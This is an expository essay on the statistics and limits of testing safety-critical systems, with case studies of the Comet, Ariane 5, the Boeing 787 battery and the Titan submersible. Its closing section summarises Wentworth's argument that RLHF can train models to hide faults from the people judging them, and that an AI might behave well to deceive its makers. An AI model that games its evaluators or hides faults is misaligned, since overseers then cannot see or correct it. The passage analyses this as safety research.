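Some systems need far less testing time because they make few decisions in use and engineers can test each one quickly. A flight-control computer makes ten or more decisions a second, but Butler and Finelli also considered a system that receives one input a day. A ten-hour mission then contains, on average, less than half an input, so the requirement allows about one failure in 400 million inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at that rate is 1.32 years. By the $3/p$ rule, 95 per cent confidence would take about four years on one machine.

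They doubted that this exception would help much. Engineers can't choose how often a flight-control system has to act, and systems that act rarely tend to do more work each time, which makes each test slower. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right.

Faster computers have since made the exception more useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes an automated rig at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that tested a control algorithm already in service. The rig checked each answer against an executable version of the specification and ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could run the 4.6 million tests needed for 99 per cent confidence in a rate of at most one failure per million demands in under eight minutes.

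Such a machine could also test every possible input of a small program. Ashmore's example takes three eight-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which make 134 million combinations, and he estimates that the machine could test them all within a day. The result of an exhaustive test does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it stays valid when the mix of inputs changes. But the test covers only the inputs that engineers have listed, and satellite signals were not officially an input to the software that failed near a jammer. Ashmore adds that the requirements may be wrong, and that the test hardware may differ from the hardware in service.

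### What earlier knowledge adds

Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the problem in a more intuitive form in 1993. An engineer who has watched a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and who knows nothing else about it, can give it only an even chance of running for another $t_0$ hours. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate $\lambda$ as equally likely at the start. A system with rate $\lambda$ survives $t_0$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, so high rates lose weight as the record grows, and the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is

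$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (t_0+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda}=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the result is one half. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting through the next year without a failure, the system needs a failure-free record of 19 years. A record therefore supports predictions over periods much shorter than itself.

The engineer usually does know something else, and Bayesian statistics can include it. Before testing, the engineer assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities as results come in. The initial probabilities are called a *prior*. But few engineers could honestly give a full prior, and when failures are rare the answer depends heavily on the one they choose. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the engineer states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 per cent confident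 that the system meets its design goal", and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. In 2013 American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Suppose the makers of a car aim to be a hundred times safer than that, and want to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Let $\varepsilon$ be their goal, $p$ the human rate, and $\theta$ their confidence before road testing that they have met the goal. The least favourable prior puts the remaining probability, $1-\theta$, just above $p$, where unsafe cars are hardest to tell from safe ones. After $n$ miles without a death, the odds that the car is safer than $p$ are then about

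$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\;e^{\,n(p-\varepsilon)}.$$

The first factor comes from what the makers knew beforehand, and the second from the record. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. If the makers were 90 per cent confident beforehand, they start with odds of 9 to 1, so the record only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. If they were 10 per cent confident, the record has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. The $3/p$ rule, which does not include prior knowledge, gives 275 million.

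The dispute about theory is therefore partly a matter of arithmetic. Knowing how a system works can replace a great deal of testing, and without that knowledge even the $3/p$ rule may require too little. But prior confidence in the system needs support from theory and service experience. According to Zhao and colleagues, this could come from proving that a simple emergency-stop system is correct and counting how many systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be sound. An engineer who merely feels 90 per cent confident cannot use that feeling to justify driving 206 million fewer miles. And if the engineer has prior grounds only for believing that the car meets the goal, no failure-free record, however long, will justify a claim that the car is better than the goal.

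Littlewood describes a design that uses this kind of knowledge well. Sizewell B's protection software has about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Nobody would believe that the software is perfect, but engineers might prove that the simple system is. If they put the chance that the simple system is imperfect at one in 100, and the software fails on one demand in 10,000, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This calculation still assumes that doubts about the two systems are independent, which Littlewood considers more plausible than assuming that two complicated programs fail independently. Testing could support the figure of one in 10,000 and proof the figure of one in 100, but no feasible test could support one in a million directly.

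The possibility that a system has no faults also helps because a faultless system will not fail however long it runs. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this to explain how regulators could reasonably approve a new airliner. Airbus A320s had made over 62 million flights by then, while tests before approval might amount to about a thousand flights, too few to show that an aircraft will be safe over 62 million. But regulators only have to predict the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If strong evidence from design and checking makes it likely that the software has no faults, a thousand flights may be enough for that period. The flights in those six months then add to the evidence for approving the next six, with a larger fleet.

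But more hours do not always help. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered an assessor who has some doubt that the trials are independent. Easy conditions may last a long time, so that even a poor system produces a long run of successes. In their example, the assessor's most cautious estimate of confidence first rises as the failure-free record grows, then falls and eventually approaches zero. It falls because a poor system in easy conditions explains a long enough run better than a good system that fails occasionally. The more the assessor doubts independence, the sooner this happens.

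### A small share of new conditions

All these calculations assume that future use resembles the record. Suppose instead that a share $q$ of future demands is of a kind that the record does not contain. The total failure probability is

$$P=(1-q)\,p_{\text{old}}+q\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

A longer record lowers the upper bound on $p_{\text{old}}$ but does not constrain $p_{\text{new}}$. If $q$ is 0.1 per cent and the record is so long that $p_{\text{old}}$ is practically zero, $P$ could still be anywhere from zero to 0.1 per cent, because the system might fail every time it meets the new kind. Extending the record further cannot lower that upper limit without some assumption about the new demands.

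Ladkin and Littlewood describe a worst case. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it shows its internal data to technicians and stops doing its normal job. The developer knows the combination, but the engineer who buys the software may not, and the record leaves out maintenance sessions as irrelevant. If that combination turns up in one demand in a thousand in the new application, the software fails on one demand in a thousand, however long its record, even if the inputs in the old and new applications are otherwise identical.

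The formula applies only when use has changed. If a record of 30,000 demands is a fair sample of future use, a kind of demand that makes up 0.1 per cent of that use would appear in the record about 30 times, so the $3/p$ rule already covers any failures it causes.

For the engineer with the cold pressure vessel, $q$ is 1, so the formula gives no weight to the vessel's decades of service unless something, such as a toughness measurement, connects the cold morning with the warmer ones.

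If $q$ is small, far fewer trials are needed. Suppose $q$ is one in 1,000, the engineer can accept a total of one failure in 100,000 demands, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is negligible. Then $p_{\text{new}}$ only has to be below one in 100, and by the $3/p$ rule, 300 successful trials of the new kind would show that. No number of further trials in the old conditions could show it. But someone has to know what the new kind is, estimate how often it will occur, and be able to produce it. In the spring of 1964 nobody at NASA could have given a value of $q$ for oxidiser without nitric oxide, because nobody knew that it was a separate kind.

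Engineers can assume something about how the new conditions are related to the old ones. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. Its makers already had strong independent grounds for thinking it safe there, so this record is just enough for 95 per cent confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. They now want to use it in a second city. If they are certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first, it needs no more testing. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than in the first city, because they have no such independent grounds for thinking it safe in the second.

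More driving in the first city can only partly make up for this doubt. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works out an example with 200 failure-free test scenarios in the new context. With no old record, confidence that the car meets its target is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises it to about 89.9 per cent, where it levels off even if the old record grows longer. That limit depends partly on the assessor's prior beliefs about the car and about how the two contexts compare.

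### The record of driverless cars

In 2016, before companies offered driverless cars to the public on any scale, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, applied the standard statistics to them. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Showing that it was 20 per cent safer, allowing for the deaths that even a safer fleet would cause, could take about five billion miles. The report concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before putting them on sale. Paddock said at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

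Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has since driven that far many times over. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The fleet added about 50 million of those miles in three months. Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

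In the most serious category, these percentages come from small counts. For the miles up to March 2026, Waymo's safety page reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, or 47 fewer crashes. This implies about 50 crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. With three failures instead of none, the 3 in the $3/p$ rule becomes about 7.8. If the human figure of 50 is accurate and the other assumptions hold, we can be 95 per cent confident that Waymo's true rate is below about 16 per cent of the human rate. That is strong evidence of a large improvement over these miles.

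Waymo's record does not settle the question Kalra and Paddock asked about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three fatal events in 270 million miles. Even if nobody had died in crashes with Waymo's cars, the record would only just support the claim that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Waymo's comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together, and its result is clear because the injuries are far more numerous.

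A peer-reviewed study of a shorter record, 56 million miles, had similar results. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer at intersections. Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities, but its cars in this record drove only on urban roads that the company had mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). The study compares them with human drivers on ordinary streets, so it supports no conclusion about motorways.

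Kalra and Paddock were right about timing, because Waymo gathered this evidence by carrying passengers and did not have it when the service started. Waymo calls the record "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to decide whether its cars are ready for the road. If Waymo updates its software as it goes, like other developers, the record also combines miles from many versions. A strict assessor would count only the miles since the last significant update. That seems too harsh if most updates are small, but counting earlier miles requires some reason to think each new version is no worse than the last.

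An invented example shows what the record could contribute in a new place. The five cities seldom see snow. Suppose Waymo opens in a city where 5 per cent of miles are on snow, human drivers crash as often as in the other five, and its cars drive as well as before on dry roads. The cars could then have serious crashes on snow at nearly 19 times the average human rate and still do no worse than human drivers overall. About 700,000 miles on snow without a serious crash, a small distance for such a fleet, would rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. But the overall average does not measure the risk to somebody travelling on a snowy day. Showing that the cars match human drivers on snow would take about 13 million miles on snow without a serious crash.

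Some conditions affect the whole fleet at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. The cars could have met a single dark traffic light on many earlier trips, but this time many of them met dark lights on the same evening, in streets already full of confused drivers. The miles they drove that evening were not independent trials, because whatever stopped one car was likely to stop others nearby. A count of crashes also leaves out cars that block traffic without hitting anything.

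To judge how the fleet copes with emergencies like this, we would have to count emergencies rather than miles. By the $3/p$ rule, the fleet would have to handle about 30 in a row without a failure before we could be 95 per cent confident that it handles at least nine in ten. A city may wait decades for 30 large power cuts, however many miles its taxis drive.

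## Systems that passed their tests and failed in use

On 10 January 1954 a de Havilland Comet broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Its cabin had burst from metal fatigue after 1,290 pressurised flights. Four months earlier, de Havilland had finished a test in which part of a Comet cabin survived about 18,000 pressurisations.

People who put theory first often point to failures of this kind. Official investigators examined the Comet and three later systems closely enough to show what the engineers tested, what they did not test, and whether anyone at the time knew enough to notice the omission.

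### The Comet's test cabin

The de Havilland Comet's jet engines were economical only at high altitude, so it cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The pressure in its cabin was 8¼ pounds per square inch (psi) higher than the pressure outside, a difference about 50 per cent greater than usual. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) shows that the company knew it was going beyond existing experience and planned unusually thorough tests. The company also recognised that testing alone was not enough, because a laboratory can seldom reproduce service conditions completely.

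British rules required a cabin to withstand $1\tfrac13P$ without permanent deformation, where $P$ is the working pressure difference, and allowed the metal to reach its breaking strength at $2P$. De Havilland designed for $2\tfrac12P$ and tested two large sections of cabin to $2P$. The company believed that a cabin that survived $2P$ undamaged would not fail from fatigue at $P$, and the Air Registration Board, which set the rules, agreed.

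The Comet's testing relied on a test-selection hypothesis, the belief that if the cabin survived a few high loads, it would survive its intended life of about 10,000 flights. Nobody had a rule, like Froude's for scaling results from ship models to ships, for predicting from a test at one high pressure whether the cabin would survive thousands of cycles at lower pressure.

Engineers began to doubt the hypothesis in 1952, and in June 1953 the Board proposed that makers pressurise a cabin 15,000 times. De Havilland used its existing forward section, which had already been through about 2,000 pressurisations to slightly more than $P$ and about 30 to between $P$ and $2P$. The company added another 16,000 at $P$, and in September the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The margin looked ample because no Comet had made more than about 800 flights when these tests began.

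The result misled people again after the Elba crash. A committee considered fire, vibrating control surfaces and fatigue in the wings as possible causes, but de Havilland's designers still thought 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin. Comets returned to service on 23 March 1954 with many modifications. Sixteen days later, another crashed near Naples, killing 21 people.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough then put a whole Comet, G-ALYU, into a tank of water and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate each flight. If the engineers had used air, a burst would have had the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. G-ALYU had already made 1,230 flights, and it lasted 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank.

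| Cabin | Pressurisations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's forward test section | about 18,000 | Cracked at a window corner |
| G-ALYU, in service and then in the tank | 3,060 | Burst from the corner of an escape-hatch window |
| G-ALYP, near Elba | 1,290 | Burst in flight |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 900 | Broke up in flight, possibly from the same cause |

Farnborough's engineers attached strain gauges near the corners of G-ALYU's windows and estimated a stress of 43,000 psi at the edge of the skin at normal cabin pressure. The alloy broke at about 65,000 psi. De Havilland had used a figure of 28,000 psi, which was an average over two or three inches of skin rather than the peak at the edge. The company objected that the new estimate could not be right, because the stress at twice normal cabin pressure ($2P$) would then have been 86,000 psi, and the test section would have broken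 the first time it was pressurised that far.

It survived because the metal stretched. Suppose, for illustration, that the alloy begins to stretch permanently at 55,000 psi. At $2P$, the small area at the window's edge reaches 55,000 and then stretches without carrying much more, while the metal around it stays elastic. When the engineers release the pressure, the surrounding metal springs back to its original size and squeezes the stretched area. The stress there falls by the full 86,000 psi:

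$$55{,}000-86{,}000=-31{,}000\ \text{psi},$$

where the minus sign means compression. Each later flight adds 43,000 psi, so the peak is now only 12,000 psi. Fatigue cracks grow mainly while tension pulls them open, so they would grow far more slowly in this cabin than in a new one.

The highest pressure that G-ALYU had been subjected to was $1\tfrac13P$. On the same assumptions, that would have left a peak stress of about 41,000 psi, only slightly lower than in a cabin that had never been overloaded. The tests that de Havilland's engineers used to prove their section's strength had made it more durable than the cabins that carried passengers.

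The Court thought this explained the long test life at least in part, but said there could be no direct proof. The test section also had a stiff bulkhead near the windows, which may have changed the stresses around them. Experience suggested that the fatigue lives of cabins built to the same drawings could differ by a factor of at least nine when stresses were high. The lives of the three complete aircraft differed by a factor of a little over three, which is within that range. But the test section lasted 20 times as long as the Naples aircraft, and ordinary variation probably does not explain a difference that large.

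One witness, the Board's chief technical officer Walter Tye, was not fully convinced that fatigue had caused the crashes. He thought two failures at around 1,000 flights were improbable if a typical cabin lasted about 3,000. But he could not suggest another cause, and salvagers had recovered the piece of G-ALYP's roof where the break began, which showed fatigue at a bolt hole beside a window for a radio aerial. They recovered almost nothing from the deeper water off Naples, so the Court reached no firm conclusion about the crash there.

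Engineers already had much of the knowledge that would have exposed the problem. They had studied metal fatigue for a century, and the public knew enough about it that the Crown's counsel opened the inquiry by citing a Nevil Shute novel on the subject, as Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported. Engineers also had strain gauges and approximate methods for calculating the stress around an opening in a pressurised shell. De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, knew that the earlier overpressure might have lengthened the life of the test section, but he thought the margin was large enough to cover this effect.

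The Court accepted that as a reasonable judgement given what was known at the time. Harper knew the direction of the error but not its size, and nobody could have told him. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, British rules soon required makers to run the fatigue test on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. This made it unnecessary to know the size of the error.

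### Ariane 5's inherited software

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, carrying four scientific satellites and no crew. It behaved normally for the first 36 seconds, according to the European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996). Then both inertial reference systems, which work out the rocket's position and motion, failed at almost the same time. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of an independent board, puts the break-up at about 40 seconds and a height of 3,700 metres.

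Ariane 5 used an inertial reference unit whose design and software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The unit had worked on dozens of Ariane 4 flights, but Ariane 5 followed a different path early in its flight and built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast.

The software used that velocity to calculate a value called the horizontal bias. It stored the value as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits have $2^{16}=65{,}536$ possible patterns, so such an integer can only range from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded the upper limit. If the bias is roughly proportional to horizontal velocity, it would have reached only about 6,500 on an Ariane 4 at the same moment in flight.

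The program had no instructions for handling a number too large to convert. The processor raised an error, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air broke it up.

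Years earlier, programmers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to save processing time, reasoning that physical limits or a large margin would keep the values small. That reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, but the board found no sign that anybody had checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory.

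The calculation that failed served no purpose in flight. It was part of a routine that aligned the unit before lift-off. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because this had once made it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

The engineers had two chances to catch the fault on the ground, the first when the supplier tested the reference unit by itself. The supplier tested it for the physical conditions of an Ariane 5 launch, but not with the rocket's countdown and trajectory. As BTW Media, a technology news site, reports, the unit's specification left out the Ariane 5 trajectory data. The partners had agreed to this, so the supplier had no trajectory requirement to test against.

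The second opportunity was the simulation of the whole guidance system, which did use the new trajectory. The engineers replaced the real reference units with a computer model of their output, because they regarded the units as already qualified and thought real ones would make the simulation less precise. The model produced the readings of a working unit, so the simulation could not reveal that a real one would stop.

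The board thought a test with the real unit would have been feasible. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software in a simulation using the actual trajectory, and the software failed as it had in flight. In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, flying the software on Ariane 4 was a reliable criterion but not a valid one, because no Ariane 4 flight could produce a number large enough to reveal the fault.

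The people involved had the theory they needed. Any programmer knows the largest number that fits in 16 bits, and the project's own engineers had calculated the trajectory. But different people had these two pieces of information, and nobody was responsible for comparing them.

### The Boeing 787's battery

On 7 January 2013, cleaners at Boston's airport found smoke in a parked Japan Airlines Boeing 787 after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and saw two flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. Nine days later, a battery of the same model overheated on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing.

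*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Boston fire, traces the fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight lithium-ion cells. The cell went into *thermal runaway*, in which heat speeds up the chemical reactions that produce more heat, and the other seven cells followed.

Before approval, Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent, releasing hot gas and fluid, about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown for less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of failures in that time was

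$$\frac{52{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000}=0.0052,$$

and the chance of two or more was about one in 74,000. The observed rate was at least 385 times the predicted one. Two events are few, but even after a generous allowance for bad luck, the true rate was probably at least 70 times as high as Boeing had calculated.

The prediction was wrong about how often failures would happen, and the tests were also misleading about their consequences. GS Yuasa, the battery's maker, had driven a nail into a cell of a development battery to imitate an internal short circuit. The cell released smoke, but the failure did not spread to neighbouring cells. Boeing therefore did not consider in its safety analysis that one short-circuited cell could make the others fail.

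According to the NTSB, such tests did not represent the aircraft because GS Yuasa had not tested the battery under the most severe conditions possible in service, and because the battery it tested differed from the design used in the 787. Japanese investigators, who examined the battery from the second incident, concluded that the development test had understated the effects of a short circuit because it had not properly reproduced the battery's installation on board, including its electrical surroundings.

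Whether a failure spreads depends on how much heat reaches the next cell and how close that cell already is to its limit, so a warm battery has less margin than a cool one. Investigators later found that drawing the maximum current heated the battery unevenly, enough to expose a cell to dangerous temperatures. A nail test on an isolated battery at a mild temperature could show that a cell might fail without the failure spreading, but not that this would always be the case.

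Investigators also visited GS Yuasa's factory, where they saw welding that could leave loose debris in the cells and inspections that could not reliably find debris or wrinkled windings. Either defect can cause a short circuit. Testing a handful of good batteries would have given little warning of these defects, because a defect might be present in only one cell among thousands.

The danger was well known. In 2006 manufacturers had recalled millions of laptop batteries because stray metal particles could short-circuit their cells. The FAA's special conditions for the 787's batteries required a design that prevented self-sustaining rises in temperature. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, quotes the NTSB's finding that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of an internal short circuit and that the FAA had failed to notice.

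Boeing needed to assume that some cell would fail and find out what happened next, in the final battery, installed as it would be on the aircraft and as hot as it might get. It could do this without predicting which cell would fail or when, which nobody could have done. Boeing eventually designed its repair on the assumption that a cell would fail. Among other changes, it put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft.

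### Titan's carbon-fibre hull

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. One of them was Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, which built and operated the submersible. The wreck lies about 3,800 metres down, where the water pressure is roughly 380 times atmospheric pressure.

Crewed vessels for such depths usually have hulls of steel or titanium. OceanGate used a carbon-fibre cylinder with walls about five inches thick and titanium rings glued to its ends. Carbon-fibre composite is layers of fibre in hardened resin. It is very strong when pulled along the fibres, but deep water squeezes a hull from outside, which can make the layers buckle or separate.

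OceanGate tested one-third-scale models in a pressure chamber, and some imploded. It took its first full-size hull to great depth and scrapped it after a crack appeared in 2019. The replacement passed a chamber test and then reached the Titanic about a dozen times in 2021 and 2022. But the company never tested a full-size hull of the final design to failure through repeated dives, so nobody knew how many dives the hull would survive.

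If the dozen successful dives were independent trials with the same risk, they would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance of failure above about 22 per cent per dive. Even this limit is too favourable, because each dive could weaken the hull for the next.

Rush responded by monitoring the hull during dives. Acoustic sensors would pick up the sound of breaking fibres, strain gauges would measure how the hull deformed, and the pilot would surface if the readings became alarming. This assumed that recognisable warning signs would appear early enough for a slow ascent. To know which readings were alarming, OceanGate would have needed records from similar hulls it had tested to destruction.

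On 15 July 2022, as Titan surfaced from its 80th dive, the people inside heard a loud bang. Rush attributed it to the hull shifting in its frame. The NTSB concluded in its October 2025 report that layers of the hull had separated. On later dives, the strain gauges recorded a change in how the hull behaved, but OceanGate's analysis of the data was flawed, and the company did not realise it had to take Titan out of service.

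In August 2025, the US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation likewise criticised OceanGate for relying on Titan's monitoring system without properly analysing its data. After the system recorded that data, the company left Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter, and the hull failed on dive 88.

Engineers had less theory to rely on here than in the other three cases, and no well-tried method for predicting how long a thick carbon-fibre hull would last under repeated external pressure. But OceanGate had been told this. In 2018 members of the Marine Technology Society drafted a letter warning Rush that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe and urging him to have an independent body assess the vessel. Nor did anyone need a theory of composites to see from the last readings that the hull had changed, because after a loud bang it deformed differently at the same depth.

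### Missing theory, unused theory and skipped tests

The four failures involved quite different mistakes, although "they lacked a theory" could describe them all. Engineers may have lacked knowledge that nobody had, failed to use knowledge that they or their colleagues had, or skipped a test that needed no new knowledge.

| Case | Theory that nobody had | Available knowledge that went unused | Feasible test that nobody ran |
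|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | In part: how much the overpressure lengthened the test section's life | Peak stresses at windows; the direction of the overpressure effect | A fatigue test on a complete, unused cabin, though no rule yet required one |
| Ariane 5 | None | The new trajectory and the limit of a 16-bit number | The real unit with the new trajectory |
| Boeing 787 | None that the design needed | The danger of internal short circuits and thermal runaway | A short circuit in the final battery as installed, in the worst conditions |
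| Titan | In part: how to predict the hull's life | Failed models, expert warnings and changed strain readings | Repeated loading of a full-size hull until it failed |

Missing theory contributed to two of the four cases but does not fully explain either. In all four, relevant knowledge was available but not used. A feasible test would probably have exposed the fault in each case, although it is harsh to say that de Havilland skipped such a test, since the company ran more fatigue cycles than the regulator was proposing.

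This count is a problem for the strongest theory-first view, which holds that engineers must wait for a mature account of how a system works. The Ariane engineers could have found their fault by running the real unit on the data it would receive in flight. That rule involves hardly any theory, and a similar one would have worked for the 787's battery. Engineers can follow both rules without foreseeing how the system will fail.

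Defenders of theory can cite the Comet. An engineer who knew nothing about how metal stretches would have expected a cabin that had been through 30 overpressures to do worse in the test than a new one, because it had already been under more stress. The engineer would have needed to understand the metal to see that the overpressures had made the test easier to pass.

Farnborough's tank test was also imperfect, since it left out engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. The investigators could accept this because they knew enough about fatigue to say that both would shorten the cabin's life. They estimated that the 3,060 flights in the tank were equivalent to perhaps 2,500 in service. Without this modest use of theory, they could not have told whether the omission made the test overestimate or underestimate the cabin's life.

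The four cases cannot show how often testing without theory goes wrong, because we chose only systems that failed. Suppose that 1,000 new systems enter service, 900 without a good theory and 100 with one, and that 1 per cent of each group fails. Nine of the ten systems that fail will lack a good theory, even though having one made no difference. To learn whether theory helps, we would also need to know about the 990 systems that did not fail.

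The count also depends on which failures are included. If the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, whose designers did not know that wind could set a light deck twisting, replaced Ariane 5, missing theory would account for a much larger share of the failures. Official inquiries may also bias the count towards unused knowledge. Investigators work back from the failure, so the neglected fact that caused it stands out from thousands of irrelevant ones. In 1953, for example, Harper's doubt about the test section was one of many small uncertainties in a large project.

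Some of the cases allow a fairer comparison within themselves. Engineers had normally relied on a strong static test to guard against fatigue in airliners with about two-thirds of the Comet's cabin pressure. Ariane 5's inertial reference unit had worked for years on Ariane 4. In both cases the old evidence was sound until one quantity increased, and the engineers knew that it had increased. Engineers also knew that lithium-ion batteries were new to the 787 and that carbon fibre was unusual for a deep-diving hull. Unlike the loss of nitric oxide from the Apollo oxidiser, none of these changes was hidden.

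A new feature will not necessarily fail, however. The Comet was also the first airliner with jet engines, and investigators dismantled all four engines recovered off Elba and found no fault that could have caused the crash. De Havilland had already been flying jet engines in fighters for several years.

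## Whether failures can be seen, survived and repaired

When a Comet's cabin burst in a water tank at Farnborough, engineers lost one old aircraft and could see where the break had started. A similar failure near Elba had killed everyone aboard and left investigators guessing at the cause.

*Iterative design* means building something, observing what fails, repairing it and trying again. For this to work, somebody has to notice the failure and find its cause, or at least a change that makes it stop. The failure must not destroy more than people can bear to lose. There also has to be a next attempt, and the failure has to appear soon enough to affect it. The F-1's engineers had all these conditions on their test stand.

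Others have not always been able to see, survive and repair failures. Inspectors did not stop cracks from spreading through the skin of Aloha's airliner. Steamboat boiler explosions were obvious, but for decades owners could not agree on what caused them. The implosion of the Titan submersible killed the man who would have ordered any repairs.

Having several attempts improves the chance of success even if engineers learn nothing between them. If each launch of a new rocket has a 30 per cent chance of success, ten launches have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Engineers who make repairs between launches can expect to do better. But if the first failure rules out any more launches, the chance of success remains 30 per cent.

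### Failures that nobody sees

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) asks what this means for advanced AI. Iterative design works well in most technical fields. Wentworth reasons that if it also works for AI, people will probably see the problems, fix them and survive, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should study how iteration could fail. AI researchers had already discussed two ways this could happen. A system's abilities might jump so suddenly that its makers had to get the design right the first time, or a system might behave well in order to deceive them. Wentworth thinks some more ordinary problems are harder to avoid.

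He imagines a software executive who pays developers more when fewer error messages reach his dashboard. The developers may fix some errors, but they also start writing programs that fail without reporting anything. Customers still have the problems, but the executive no longer hears about them.

Wentworth sees the same incentive in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train AI models. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they liked. This rewards good behaviour, but also bad behaviour that the judges mistake for good, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

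Suppose a model has 100 faults, and the judges would notice 80 of them. Training removes 70 of those 80 and changes the other 10 into forms that the judges miss. The model is better, with 30 faults left, but the judges cannot see any of them and may conclude that it has none.

A company can guard against this with tests that play no part in training, much as the executive could count complaints from customers. But when such a test reveals a fault, the company will want to train the fault away. If it then uses the same test to check whether the fault is gone, the test has become part of the training.

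People can also miss a failure because they never think to look for it. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works and he publishes the plans, but the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. He would have learned this from the model if he had asked. Even thorough testing of the generator as a source of power would not have prompted him to ask.

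Someone could ask the model what else he ought to ask, but that may not help if he cannot check the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the enemy's strange procedure lets him see from afar. The lord knows too little to judge between them. He could test the claims by making some powder, but Wentworth thinks it dubious for him to mix explosives using a procedure he does not understand, from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

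Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but it did its damage slowly. Wentworth argues that no laboratory trial of the fuel could have revealed the harm, because a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because some of the relevant knowledge was available, as it was with Ariane 5 and the 787's battery. People had long known that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 workers died at American plants that made the additive. But nobody could have quickly measured what small doses would do to a whole population.

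The most fundamental problem Wentworth describes arises when people cannot measure what they want. His example comes from Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many arguments and keep whichever ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice cannot use this method, because no quick result shows whether Bob decided well. If the helper measures Bob's confidence instead, trial and error will find ways to make him confident. Bridge builders, by contrast, know what they want and can tell that a bridge has failed when it falls down. Wentworth thinks that working out what people want is a central part of making advanced AI safe.

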